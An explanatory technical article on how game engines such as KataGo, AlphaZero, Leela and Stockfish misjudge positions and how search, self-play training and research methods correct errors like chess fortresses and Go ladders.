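KataGo can play a move with fewer visits than the most visited one if that move has a higher lower confidence bound, which is the average evaluation minus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose that in the example with 800 visits, individual evaluations vary around each average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the margin is three standard errors. The main move's bound is −0.04 and the odd move's is 0.43, so the program plays the odd move. If the odd move had averaged 0.5 over only two visits, its bound would be −0.14, and the program would play the main move.

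This method had a fault that kept the bound from working on the move with the highest prior. The developers estimate that fixing it gained about 10 Elo. But the margin, like averaging, doesn't help against an error that the network repeats in every position after a move.

A second safeguard is to give uncertain evaluations less weight when the search averages them. KataGo's newer networks provide an estimate of their own uncertainty about each position for this purpose. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (June 2021), KataGo's developer, lightvector, put the gain from all of that version's search improvements at about 75 Elo with the same network. Lightvector added that about half of this gain might also apply to older networks, but didn't attribute any part of it to a particular change.

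KataGo also corrects evaluations during the search, as Stockfish does with its correction history, but it groups positions by the local pattern around the last move instead of by pawn structure. Its developers estimate that the correction gains 20 to 50 Elo in searches of several thousand playouts. In version 1.16.4, KataGo stopped applying it after passes, which give the program too little information to distinguish positions. Both programs' corrections miss any error that the network repeats throughout the line.

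### Good moves that the prior hides

Search examines a move later if its prior is low, even when that move is the opponent's refutation or the only one that saves the game. In one exploit that Wang and colleagues found, involving passing too early, a low prior kept KataGo's search from finding the error.

The delays multiply when a plan depends on more than one unlikely move. Suppose the odd move in the first example works only because of a follow-up that also has a prior of 0.001. Until the search examines that follow-up, the odd move looks no better than the main one and receives one visit for every 600 to the main move. The search tries the follow-up only after about 600 visits to the position where it can be played, so it would need roughly 360,000 visits to find the plan.

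Lightvector gives an extreme example. KataGo lets users add a bonus for chosen moves, and someone could attach an enormous one to the corner point of the board, which is normally a terrible place to play. The network was not trained with such a bonus and gives the move almost no prior probability. The bonus has no effect, however large, until the move gets at least one playout.

Lightvector also points out that when KataGo overlooks a move, the real blind spot may be a later move in the same line. The developers find such positions and add them to the training games so that the network learns a better prior. For interactive analysis, they made the search explore more widely at the root, which found some blind-spot moves without retraining. In October 2025, they added an experimental feature that stores such discoveries, so that KataGo is more likely to find the move when the user steps back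 to an earlier position.

Always searching more widely can weaken play, because the program averages the results. When KataGo ran too many searches in parallel, some examined poor moves because others were already covering the good ones. The low scores entered the averages, and the program missed tactics or played very strange moves. Version 1.9.0 largely fixed this.

A better prior is the more direct solution. *Analysing KataGo* found that networks with stronger priors chose better moves on positions where perfect play is known. On these positions, KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against a perfect solver.

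### When the environment changes after training

A prior can also become wrong when the environment changes. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to cross an 8×8 maze from one corner to the opposite one. Two walls divided the maze, each with one gap, for example on the left in the first wall and on the right in the second. They then moved the gaps. The search used the correct new map, but the network had learned its priors and values on the old one.

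When both gaps changed sides, standard AlphaZero failed, and even a fairly large search budget barely helped. Removing the prior from the selection rule improved results after some of the milder changes but still left the agent far from good play. The values were also wrong, and without a prior the search spread over so many moves that it couldn't look far ahead.

The values were hard to correct because walking into a wall carried no penalty. The agent stayed where it was, next to a square that the network still rated highly. The search could lower that rating only through discounting, which multiplied a reward by 0.95 for each step of delay, so halving a value took about 14 wasted steps.

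Tamassia and Böhmer set c to 0, so that the search always followed the highest average and went deeper. They also kept the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next and removed any branch that returned to a square already on the same path. Together, these three changes produced nearly optimal play in every maze, even with small search budgets.

Blocking repeated squares mattered most. Without it, performance in the two reversed mazes fell almost to zero at every budget, and in one test a search of 512 positions never got past the wall. The other two changes made the most difference when the budget was small. With repetitions blocked, following the highest average forced the search onwards even though the evaluator was faulty, until it reached squares where the old values were no longer misleading, and eventually the goal.

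These mazes have no opponent to refute a bad plan, so the remedy may not work in board games. But the results show that more search alone may not overcome a misleading network, even when the search uses the exact rules.

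## How self-play training corrects the errors that search finds

In Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes, the values stayed wrong because the agents had finished training before the walls moved. AlphaZero's values can change during training because it keeps playing games with its current network and adjusting the network to fit the results. If its search favours an overrated position, AlphaZero reaches that position in its own games, loses from it and lowers the position's value.

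### The training loop

AlphaZero starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. When a game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Each position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets. One is z, and the other is the share of visits π(a) that the search gave to each move a. As Silver and colleagues set it out, training adjusts the network to reduce

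(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its prior for move a, and θ stands for its weights. The first term measures how far the predicted result is from the actual one. The second is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares. The third keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

The updated network then plays both sides of the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in chess and 21 million in Go, with searches of 800 visits per move. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the best earlier one only if it beat it by a set margin. AlphaZero had no such test, but Wu kept a version of it for KataGo, where a new network must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one.

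### One overrated position

Suppose White can sacrifice a knight to attack Black's king, but Black can win with accurate defence. The network scores the position after the sacrifice at +0.6 for White, although its true value is −1. White's search therefore chooses the sacrifice. Black's searches usually find the defence, so White loses 95 of 100 such games and wins the other five.

The average result, −0.9, is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so training moves the score from +0.6 towards −0.9. In later searches, the first visit to the sacrifice returns a low score, so most of the remaining visits go to other moves. Those visit counts become the new policy target, so the sacrifice's prior falls too. The network uses the same weights to score other positions, so it will probably lower its scores for similar sacrifices.

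The policy target can reflect what search finds even if it is never played on the board. If White's search finds Black's defence after 500 visits and turns to another move, the visit shares reflect this even though White never plays the sacrifice. The value target, by contrast, reflects only what happened in the game.

A single result is also a crude label, because it applies to every position in the game. White's sound opening moves get a −1 along with the sacrifice, and only other games with the same opening can correct this. KataGo gets more precise feedback by predicting who will own each point at the end of the game. If White lost because a group in one corner died, the largest ownership errors are in that corner. When Wu removed the ownership and score targets from a two-day training run, the program was 190 Elo weaker.

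The correction also depends on games reaching a real result, as Braun found in an earlier version of his chess program. He had left late endgame positions out of the training data so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate it. Since the program would not train on these positions, he had it search them only lightly to save computation. The program then failed to finish many winning endgames within the move limit, and a score from its own search replaced the missing result. At the worst point, 27 to 32% of games hit the limit and 36 to 38% of new training positions were labeled with such a score. These unreliable labels made endgame play worse, which left more games unfinished. Play recovered after Braun restored fully searched endgames and changed several other settings, so he could not tell how much each change had helped.

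### In what sense this is adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that a network gets wrong and add them to its training data with the correct labels. Self-play does something similar without a separate attacker. The search picks high-scoring moves, which lead to overrated positions more often than random moves would because of the optimizer's curse. The results of the games then serve as training labels for those positions. Since the program uses the same kind of search in matches, it trains on many of the positions that its search will later favour.

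This works only if the opponent punishes the error. Against a weak opponent, the knight sacrifice would often win, and the results would seem to confirm the score of +0.6. In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the program, so Black may miss a defence early in training but find it regularly a million games later.

The correction works better for overrated moves than for underrated ones, because the program plays an overrated move and learns from the result, but avoids an underrated move and so gets no result to learn from. Playing both sides helps, because if the network underrates a position for White, it overrates it for Black, and Black will enter it given the chance. But if only White can choose to enter the position, the error may last until randomness in move selection leads White to try it.

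### Value errors in rarely visited positions

For each position that a game reaches, a training search evaluates hundreds that the game never reaches, and those get no outcome label. The labels are also spread very unevenly across positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in training games of AlphaZero-style programs for Connect Four and Pentago. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the nth most common position appears in proportion to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. When α = 1, the 1,000th most common position appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. Random play produces a similar pattern, so the unevenness comes mainly from the way game trees branch.

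Neumann and Gros confirmed in Connect Four, using true values from a solver, that a network's value error tended to be larger on rarer positions. The solver needed far less time for the rare positions, which have fewer continuations left to examine, so difficulty cannot explain the larger errors. The networks were most accurate on the positions that are hardest to solve because they had seen those positions most often.

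Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that such errors can coexist with perfect play. Their AlphaZero program soon learned to play tic-tac-toe optimally. They compared its value network's estimates with the true values of all legal positions. Many estimates were badly wrong, and some predicted a near-certain loss in a won position or a near-certain win in a lost one. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

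Connect Four and 4×4 tic-tac-toe have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues looked for errors by making trained programs play 100,000 games in which each side always chose the move with the lowest probability after search. They kept the endgame positions where the squared value error was above 1. This left 10,241 positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, with an average squared error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. On a scale from −1 to +1, a squared error of 2.63 means the value was off by about 1.6.

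These averages cover only the bad cases the method was designed to collect, and the counts don't show what share of all positions those cases make up. But in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, three separately trained networks each gave poor values to more than 10,000 positions, so the problem was not limited to one training run.

The program could still play well because its search avoided most of these positions or looked far enough ahead to reach the end of the game. Even where its values were wrong, its priors were often right. In one tic-tac-toe position, the policy picked a winning move while the value predicted a loss. The training loss allows this because it scores the two outputs separately and doesn't require them to agree.

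Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors with two changes to training. The program sometimes chose its move by looking one move ahead with the value network alone, which sends it into positions that the network overrates. They also added a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position, and chose the copy whose value differed most from the original's. On the positions they had collected, the average squared error fell by 55% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 45% in Connect Four. Some of this improvement may come from selection, since a different network will tend to do better on positions chosen because the first network failed on them.

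### Errors that both players share

More visits to a position do not help if both players misjudge it in the same way. Suppose Black could kill a large White group with an unlikely sequence of moves, but the network rates the group as safe. Black then doesn't attack the group, and White doesn't defend it. The group survives, White wins, and training on that result reinforces the network's mistake.

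If Black finds the killing sequence in two games out of 100 and White wins the rest, the average result for White is +0.96. That number accurately predicts self-play results but is a terrible estimate of the position's true value. Training on outcomes teaches the network to predict results between players with its own weaknesses.

A single search can start a correction. When it finds the killing move, it gives that move more visits, and training on the visit counts raises the move's prior, so later searches are likely to find it sooner. But training searches are too short to find some plans. In the earlier PUCT example, a plan that needed two moves with priors of 0.001 took roughly 360,000 visits to find, and AlphaZero's training searches had 800 each.

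### Making training games more varied

AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of each training search. KataGo does the same, mixing 75% of the network's prior with 25% noise. If a move with a prior of 0.001 receives half of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.126. In the PUCT example, the search would then try it after about five visits instead of 618.

A good move may still get a poor first evaluation, in which case the search drops it. KataGo therefore guarantees each root move that has had a playout at least

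√(2 × P × N)

playouts, where P is the prior including noise and N is the number of playouts so far. With P = 0.126 and N = 600, that is 12. Most of these moves really are bad, so before training the program subtracts the extra playouts from the policy target. Without forced playouts and this subtraction, Wu's two-day run ended 53 Elo lower.

A temperature, T, adds variety to the program's choice of moves. The chance of playing a move is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T. If two moves have 600 and 200 visits, the second is played 25% of the time at T = 1 and 0.4% of the time at T = 0.2. In Neumann and Gros's Connect Four games with T below 0.05, 75 to 90% of all positions visited came from a set of games that the programs kept repeating.

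Trudeau and Bowling point out that, with both methods, a random bad move can turn a winning position into a loss, and the value network then learns from the wrong result. For this reason, developers often limit the randomness to the opening, which leaves later positions less explored.

In 2.5% of positions, KataGo also tries a move that it would not normally play and runs a full search on the reply, so that the network learns how to refute the move. The value target for these positions is the search's own estimate, so any mistake that the search fails to correct remains in the target. In addition, 5% of games begin with unusual openings and continue to a real result. Wu expected these measures to have little effect on strength and added them mainly to help KataGo analyse human games.

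KataGo's playout cap randomization produces more game outcomes to train on for the same amount of computation. In its first two days of training, KataGo used 600 playouts on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. This let it play about 2.7 times as many games as it could have with 600 playouts on every move. It trained only on positions with a full search, so the policy targets stayed accurate. Removing this method lowered its rating by 87 Elo.

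Braun tried a similar scheme in chess and gave it up. The short searches used about 43% of the search effort without producing main training positions, and outcome labels were less scarce because chess games are short.

### Restarting from chosen positions

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit (2023) starts many training games from stored positions instead of the opening. One version stores positions from earlier games. Another stores positions that the search evaluated but that were never reached in a game, and playing on from them gives them real results. The games are shorter, so the program completed about twice as many in each round of training.

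In 9×9 Go, the value network's average squared error on positions from games was 0.293 with standard AlphaZero and 0.214 to 0.241 with Go-Exploit, depending on the version. On positions from the search tree, it was 0.244 with AlphaZero and 0.165 to 0.179 with Go-Exploit. At the end of training, Go-Exploit won 64 to 67% of its games against AlphaZero. The error figures compare each network with results from its own self-play, so they do not measure mistakes that both sides share.

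Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that Go-Exploit's advantage faded late in training. In their 9×9 Go experiment it finished 20 Elo behind AlphaZero. They suggest that by then the program already plays most stored positions well, so picking among them at random wastes games.

Their own method restarts games from positions with high regret. A position's regret is the average squared difference between the search's values from that position onwards and the game's final result. An extra network learns to rank positions by regret, so the program can also pick positions from the search tree that are likely to have high regret. In these experiments, half of the training games started from a position in a store of 100 such positions.

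Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, Tsai and colleagues' method gained an average of 77 Elo over AlphaZero and 89 over Go-Exploit. They also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against KataGo. Their method raised the win rate to 78.2%, while AlphaZero reached 70.2% and Go-Exploit 69.2%. The network therefore still had mistakes that self-play could correct, but ordinary self-play was no longer finding them efficiently.

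In 9×9 Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left. Some of that fall would have happened without any learning, because the program selects positions after unusually surprising results, which are unlikely to repeat, and discards them once their regret is low. The better results against KataGo are stronger evidence that the program corrected its mistakes.

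Regret is still high only when a game's result differs from the search's prediction. If both sides wrongly treat a group as safe and the game ends as predicted, regret is close to zero and doesn't lead the program to return to the position.

### Convergence and cycles

In principle, self-play could remove every error if the program kept visiting every position, which is impossible in full-size Go or chess. The rules determine the results of final positions, so the network could learn the values of the positions just before them. Once those values were right, the program would play the preceding positions correctly and their results would become reliable too, and so on back to the opening. The finished program would be unexploitable, meaning that no opponent could get more than the true value of the game against it.

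Without that coverage, a program can keep beating its previous version without getting better overall. In rock paper scissors, a program that trains to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and it would pass a test like KataGo's at every step. Fictitious play, an idealized form of self-play, avoids this by training against the average of all past versions. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, that average converges to unexploitable play. AlphaZero only partly approximates this, because it trains on stored games from recent versions but plays new games only against its latest one.

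Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles matter less as players improve. They compare a game's strategies to a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. The top is wide in the middle because there are many mediocre strategies, each with its own weaknesses, and it narrows toward the tip because few strategies are excellent. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which players use their early moves as signals and then win or lose as the cycle requires. These strategies are weak, so they belong in the wide middle of the spinning top.

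The narrowing towards the top is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues supported with experiments on nine games. Human games offer some further support, since *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on xiangqi (Chinese chess), found the most cycling at middle ratings and less towards either end.

Czarnecki and colleagues also show when training can escape a cycle. In their simplified model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose the current layer contains only rock, paper and scissors. A program that has to beat just one of them at a time can cycle among them forever, but it must move up a layer if it has to beat all three at once. If the layers near the top are small, training against a few past versions may be enough to keep the program moving up, which would help explain AlphaZero's steady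 progress.

Their experiments may have missed some cycles among strong players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) notes that they generated strategies by running minimax to different depths and MCTS with different numbers of simulations. These players all try to play well in general, and none is trained to beat a particular opponent.

Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This cycle fits the layered model badly. In the model, a cycle cannot span two layers, so all three players would have to share one, even though KataGo is rated far above an amateur. KataGo's own self-play had not produced opponents like these, and its developers later had to add positions from such games to its training.

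## Fortresses and anti-computer play in chess

Chess programs trained by self-play also make errors, and the best-known errors involve fortresses. A fortress is a position that the side with less material can hold forever because the other side cannot break through. Its true value is a draw, but engines often score it as a win for the side with more material.

An evaluator makes this mistake because extra material usually wins. Search doesn't correct it because the attacker keeps the extra material in every line, so the final positions get the same high score. The fifty-move rule would end the game in a draw, but only after 100 plies, and the attacker can restart the count by giving up a pawn. At 1.5 moves per position and 500 million positions a second, searching 100 plies would take about 26 years, unless the program could reuse results for repeated positions. A person can prove the draw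 without searching each continuation by showing that the attacker's pieces cannot break through.

Fortresses are an extreme case of the horizon problem, also called the horizon effect, because they contain no decisive event for a deeper search to find. In other positions, a deeper search usually brings that event into view. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) recalls a game from the 2004 world championship match for which Vladimir Kramnik had relied on an engine that rated his position as winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate for longer and found that his own mating attack would win.

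### Penrose's position

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed the following position as a test of how human thinking differs from a computer's. White, to move, has only the king (♔) and four pawns (♙).

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | | | | | | | | |
| **7** | ♟ | | | | | | | |
| **6** | ♚ | ♟ | ♙ | | | | | |
| **5** | ♛ | ♜ | ♟ | | ♝ | | | |
| **4** | ♜ | ♟ | ♙ | | | ♝ | | |
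| **3** | ♟ | ♙ | | | | | ♝ | |
| **2** | ♙ | | | | ♔ | | | |
| **1** | | | | | | | | |

By the usual count, Black has 33 points of material and White has 4. But Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are stuck, and its three bishops all move on dark squares, so White's king can keep moving between light squares forever, where no bishop can attack it. Of White's seven legal moves, the four king moves draw. The three pawn moves, two of which capture a rook, lose because they let Black's pieces out.

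Zahavy and colleagues gave the position to a version of AlphaZero from a shortened training run. Its policy prior was the same for every legal move. Without search, the network predicted a win for White, but after a search the score indicated a loss. The network also predicted a White win in a second position by Penrose, but search corrected that score to a draw.

They also tried variations of the first position on a web version of Stockfish that ran below full strength. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop instead of three, but not when Black had two. It also did so when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, which are worth as much as a second bishop, but not with four extra pawns. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines evaluate such positions incorrectly once the material lead passes some threshold.

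The Stockfish team says later search changes improved how the engine handles fortresses but gives no test results, so it is unclear how the newest versions score Penrose's position.

### Scores that stop rising

In a won position, a deeper search normally finds further progress and the score rises. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, proposed recognizing fortresses by the lack of this rise. They took 12 fortresses from an endgame manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky and had two leading engines, Rybka and Houdini, search each to depths of 2 to 20 plies. In all 12, both engines' scores stayed practically the same from some depth onwards.

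The experiment had no matching set of won positions, so it doesn't show how often the method would mistake a won position for a fortress. One of Guid and Bratko's other examples would cause this mistake. White appears unable to get through, and the scores of the leading moves stay flat up to 20 plies, but White can win by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka did not choose the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it chose the sacrifice from 17 plies. The shortcuts that normally let an engine search deeper had probably hidden the win.

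A flat score can also make a deeper search play worse. A 2006 version of Rybka, searching at least 4 plies without endgame tables, gave every winning position with king and rook against king the same score of 4.92, so its scores did not favor moves that brought checkmate closer. In 100 games that began 16 moves from checkmate, a 10-ply search failed to win 19. A 2-ply search gave different scores to different positions and won every game from randomly chosen starting positions. Later versions of Rybka did not have this fault.

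### Neural engines and diverse teams

The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested neural engines on fortresses in 2021. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he collected fortress positions, varied them by adding or removing pieces, and gave them to several versions of Leela. The best network did not solve them all even with a million visits. It often missed the right move because it had barely searched that move, and sometimes it chose the right move but evaluated the position incorrectly. Wider exploration helped, and Steingrimsson suggested training a group of engines with different skills.

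Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 trains only to win, while the other nine also earn a reward for placing their pieces differently from their teammates.

Each player searches a puzzle separately, and a rule then picks one player's answer. The main rule considers every player whose best score is close to the highest and picks the one with the lowest score among them, because picking the player with the highest score would risk the optimizer's curse.

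The fortress set in the table has 53 positions, and a program solves one if its score after search is close to the true result. Most are draws, so a program that scored every position as a draw would solve most of them. The second set has 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts found hard for engines. A short search is 1 million visits or two minutes, and a long one is 100 million visits or 20 minutes. For the short search, AlphaZero and the team also had only the shortened training, and the team had five players instead of ten.

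| Program | Fortress set, short search | Fortress set, long search | Hard puzzles, short search | Hard puzzles, long search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% | 32.4% | 66.0% |
| Player 0 of the team | 40.9% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 68.4% |
| Team, one answer picked by the rule | 41.5% | 49.7% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Team, at least one player right | 43.4% | 54.7% | 69.0% | 84.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
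| Crystal | 54.5% | 58.5% | 81.5% | 87.6% |

With full training and a hundred times as many visits, AlphaZero doubled its score on the hard puzzles but solved only about two more fortresses. In the long search, the team solved about two more fortresses than AlphaZero, which was no more than player 0 solved alone. The team's advantage was much clearer on the hard puzzles. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with fortress detection and more cautious pruning, did nearly as well on fortresses in two minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20.

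The team also played better chess than AlphaZero in matches from 74 openings. Player 0 was about 30 Elo stronger, and the team was about 50 Elo stronger when the researchers used results from other games to choose a player for each opening.

Training on fortresses helped far more than diversity did. In a separate test, AlphaZero from the shortened run solved under 4% of the fortress set, far below the 40.9% in the table, perhaps because the test required a more exact score. Zahavy and colleagues then started half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96%. When they trained it on 36 of the 53 positions, chosen at random, it solved 15 of the other 17. When they instead left out Penrose's position and all its variations, it solved only two of those 17. It had learned to recognize particular blocked structures, which helped little with a different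 one.

An evaluator can recognize some fortresses without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which its largest network found the only drawing move and correctly scored it as a draw, while leading minimax engines missed the fortress. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how reliably the network recognizes fortresses.

### Playing against the computer's weaknesses

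Anti-computer play exploits the horizon effect. The player keeps the pawns locked, avoids sharp tactics and prepares a slow plan whose result lies beyond the program's search depth. In October 2002, Kramnik drew an eight-game match 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz, winning the second and third games with quiet play of this kind. In the sixth, he sacrificed a piece for an attack and lost after Fritz defended well.

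The best-known later success is a 2008 game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine. As Zahavy and colleagues describe it, he closed the position and offered sacrifices, and Rybka pressed too hard and lost. This can happen when an engine's evaluator wrongly scores a blocked position as clearly better for the engine. The engine then prefers giving up a pawn to keep the game going over allowing a draw, and it may wreck its own position to avoid a draw it should have accepted.

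Such wins became rarer as engines improved. Nakamura later used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, a bot on Chess.com. However, *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that in 2025 he scored only 2 points out of 16 in online blitz games against a version of Leela that began each game without one of its knights. That score corresponds to a deficit of about 340 Elo, even with his extra knight. Blitz leaves a human little time to plan, and this version of Leela was specially tuned for such games. But a player who loses this heavily with an extra knight has little chance of steering an even game into a fortress. Engines in 2025 still misjudged some fortresses, but by then it mostly took another engine to reach one against them.

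### Tests for inconsistent evaluations

Researchers can also look for errors automatically, without knowing a position's true value, by checking whether the engine gives equal scores to positions that must have equal values. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran four such checks on Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, with 400 visits per position. Scores ranged from −1 to +1.

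| Change that should leave the score about the same | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.25 | Score changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

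In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%. If Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 0.03% of its recommended moves, this would happen about once in 55 games of 60 moves each.

Searching with eight times as many visits cut the number of these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest inconsistencies. With 1,600 visits per position, its first run found changes of more than 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling.

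Stockfish also fails such checks in shallow searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a test by Méndez and colleagues on more than 40,000 positions, which found deviations on every check. A replication, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), confirmed the result at the original depth of 10 plies. With deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent, and for each position the differences disappeared beyond some depth.

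These consistency checks would miss most fortresses because they detect jumps in the score. An engine that scores a fortress as won will probably give its mirror image the same score, and the score will stay the same after the recommended move because the attacker makes no progress. Guid and Bratko's method instead detects scores that don't change.

### How often fortresses cost a game

An engine's own search can lead it into a fortress that its evaluator rates as won. In the classic example, from a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight in a lost position. Arshak Petrosian, playing White, took it, and Hazai's pawns then closed the board and held the draw. According to Guid and Bratko, the leading programs of 2012 all took the queen as well. After the capture, Rybka rated White nearly seven pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. White could have won by leaving the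 queen alone and regrouping to attack a pawn, but that plan takes seven moves to win anything. The programs chose a large but false advantage over a smaller real one, as we would expect if search exploits the evaluator's errors.

Top engines still misjudge fortresses. In April 2025, Stockfish's evaluation showed an almost certain win against Leela, which then gave up its queen to build a fortress. Stockfish played on for 85 moves and sacrificed a rook to try to break in, but the game was drawn. McShane notes that Stockfish won the match anyway. Stockfish lost half a point to the fortress only if it had missed a win earlier.

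A few famous games aren't enough to estimate how often fortresses turn an engine's wins into draws. If it happened in one game out of 100, the engine would lose half a percentage point of its score, or about 3.5 Elo between evenly matched opponents. At one game in ten, it would lose about 35 Elo.

Tests between versions of the same engine may understate this problem, because a defender that also scores the fortress as lost is unlikely to choose moves that lead to it. Leela was able to save the 2025 game because its evaluation of the fortress differed from Stockfish's.

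## Ladders, capturing races and altered positions in Go

A ladder in Go, unlike a chess fortress, has a decisive event, but it can be 60 moves ahead on the far side of the board. Programs stronger than any human have misjudged ladders, even though beginners learn them early.

### How a ladder works

The diagram shows part of a board, with black stones as ●, white stones as ○ and the moves numbered in order.

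| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | | | ○ 7 | | |
| **4** | | ○ 3 | ● 6 | ● 8 | ○ 9 |
| **3** | ○ | ● 2 | ● 4 | ○ 5 | |
| **2** | ○ | ● | ○ 1 | | |
| **1** | | ○ | | | |

White 1 leaves the black stone at b2 with one liberty, b3. Black extends there and has two liberties, b4 and c3. White fills b4, Black extends to c3, White fills d3, and so on. Every four moves, the same shape recurs one point further up and to the right. White has only one move that keeps up the threat, and Black has only one that avoids capture.

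If the ladder runs into the edge of the board or into white stones, Black has nowhere to extend and loses the whole chain. If it runs into a black stone, Black escapes and White's long line of stones is full of weaknesses. A single stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide whether White 1 was a good move or a serious mistake.

AlphaZero-style networks usually consist of convolutional layers, which combine each point with its neighbours, so information travels only a short distance per layer. A small network may be unable to carry information between opposite corners. Larger networks can, but Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) suspect in *ELF OpenGo* that they memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. Facebook AI Research (2019), where the ELF OpenGo team worked, thought it likely that networks need extra training for each additional length of ladder.

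The search also has trouble with long ladders, because even a high probability of picking the right move at each step can leave a low probability of picking all of them. At 95% per step, the chance of following a 60-move ladder to its end is about 5%.

### ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions from online games and tested their network on them throughout training. Its mistake rate fluctuated widely. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training. In its 20 wins against professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, but the professionals could not keep the advantage. Tian and colleagues attributed these drops to weaknesses such as ladders.

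*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether trained networks contain information about ladders by freezing each network and training only a small added output, on 1.66 million examples, to predict whether the stones would escape. The results agreed with those for ELF OpenGo.

A player called xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven versions of Leela Zero, an open replication of AlphaGo Zero. In one position, a black stone in the far corner made White's ladder fail, so starting it was a mistake. Each network had 2,000 playouts. (A block is a group of layers, so more blocks mean a deeper network.)

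| Network number | Blocks | Prior for starting the ladder | Playouts spent on it | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | Avoids it |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | Avoids it |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | Avoids it |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | Starts it |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | Starts it |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | Starts it |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | Avoids it |

The weaker networks needed search to detect that the ladder failed, while the 40-block network rejected it almost at once. The three networks in between were stronger than the small ones but misjudged this position. The ten-block network gave Black's escape a prior of only 6%, so the search spent 34 playouts on it. After several steps of the ladder, the network still estimated White's winning chances at 79%, and the search went no deeper.

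A later Leela Zero network had a blind spot that was harder for search to correct. Another player in the same thread gave it a position where White had to deal with a black stone that broke the ladder. After 1.3 million playouts, the program still chose a reply that left the ladder broken, and it had tried Black's escape only three times. When the player put the escape on the board, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 playouts. KataGo handled the original position in 252 playouts.

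A contributor to *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) suggested that self-play may leave ladder errors in place because both sides share them.

### KataGo's hand-written inputs

KataGo's developer avoided the problem by writing ordinary code that works out ladders and gives the results to the network. Wu describes inputs that mark stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, now and on the previous two turns, and moves that would catch the opponent in one. The network therefore receives the outcome of a long forced line before the search has examined any of it.

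Other inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties. According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs have occasionally failed to detect that a player could capture a very large group on the next move, which an intermediate human would easily see.

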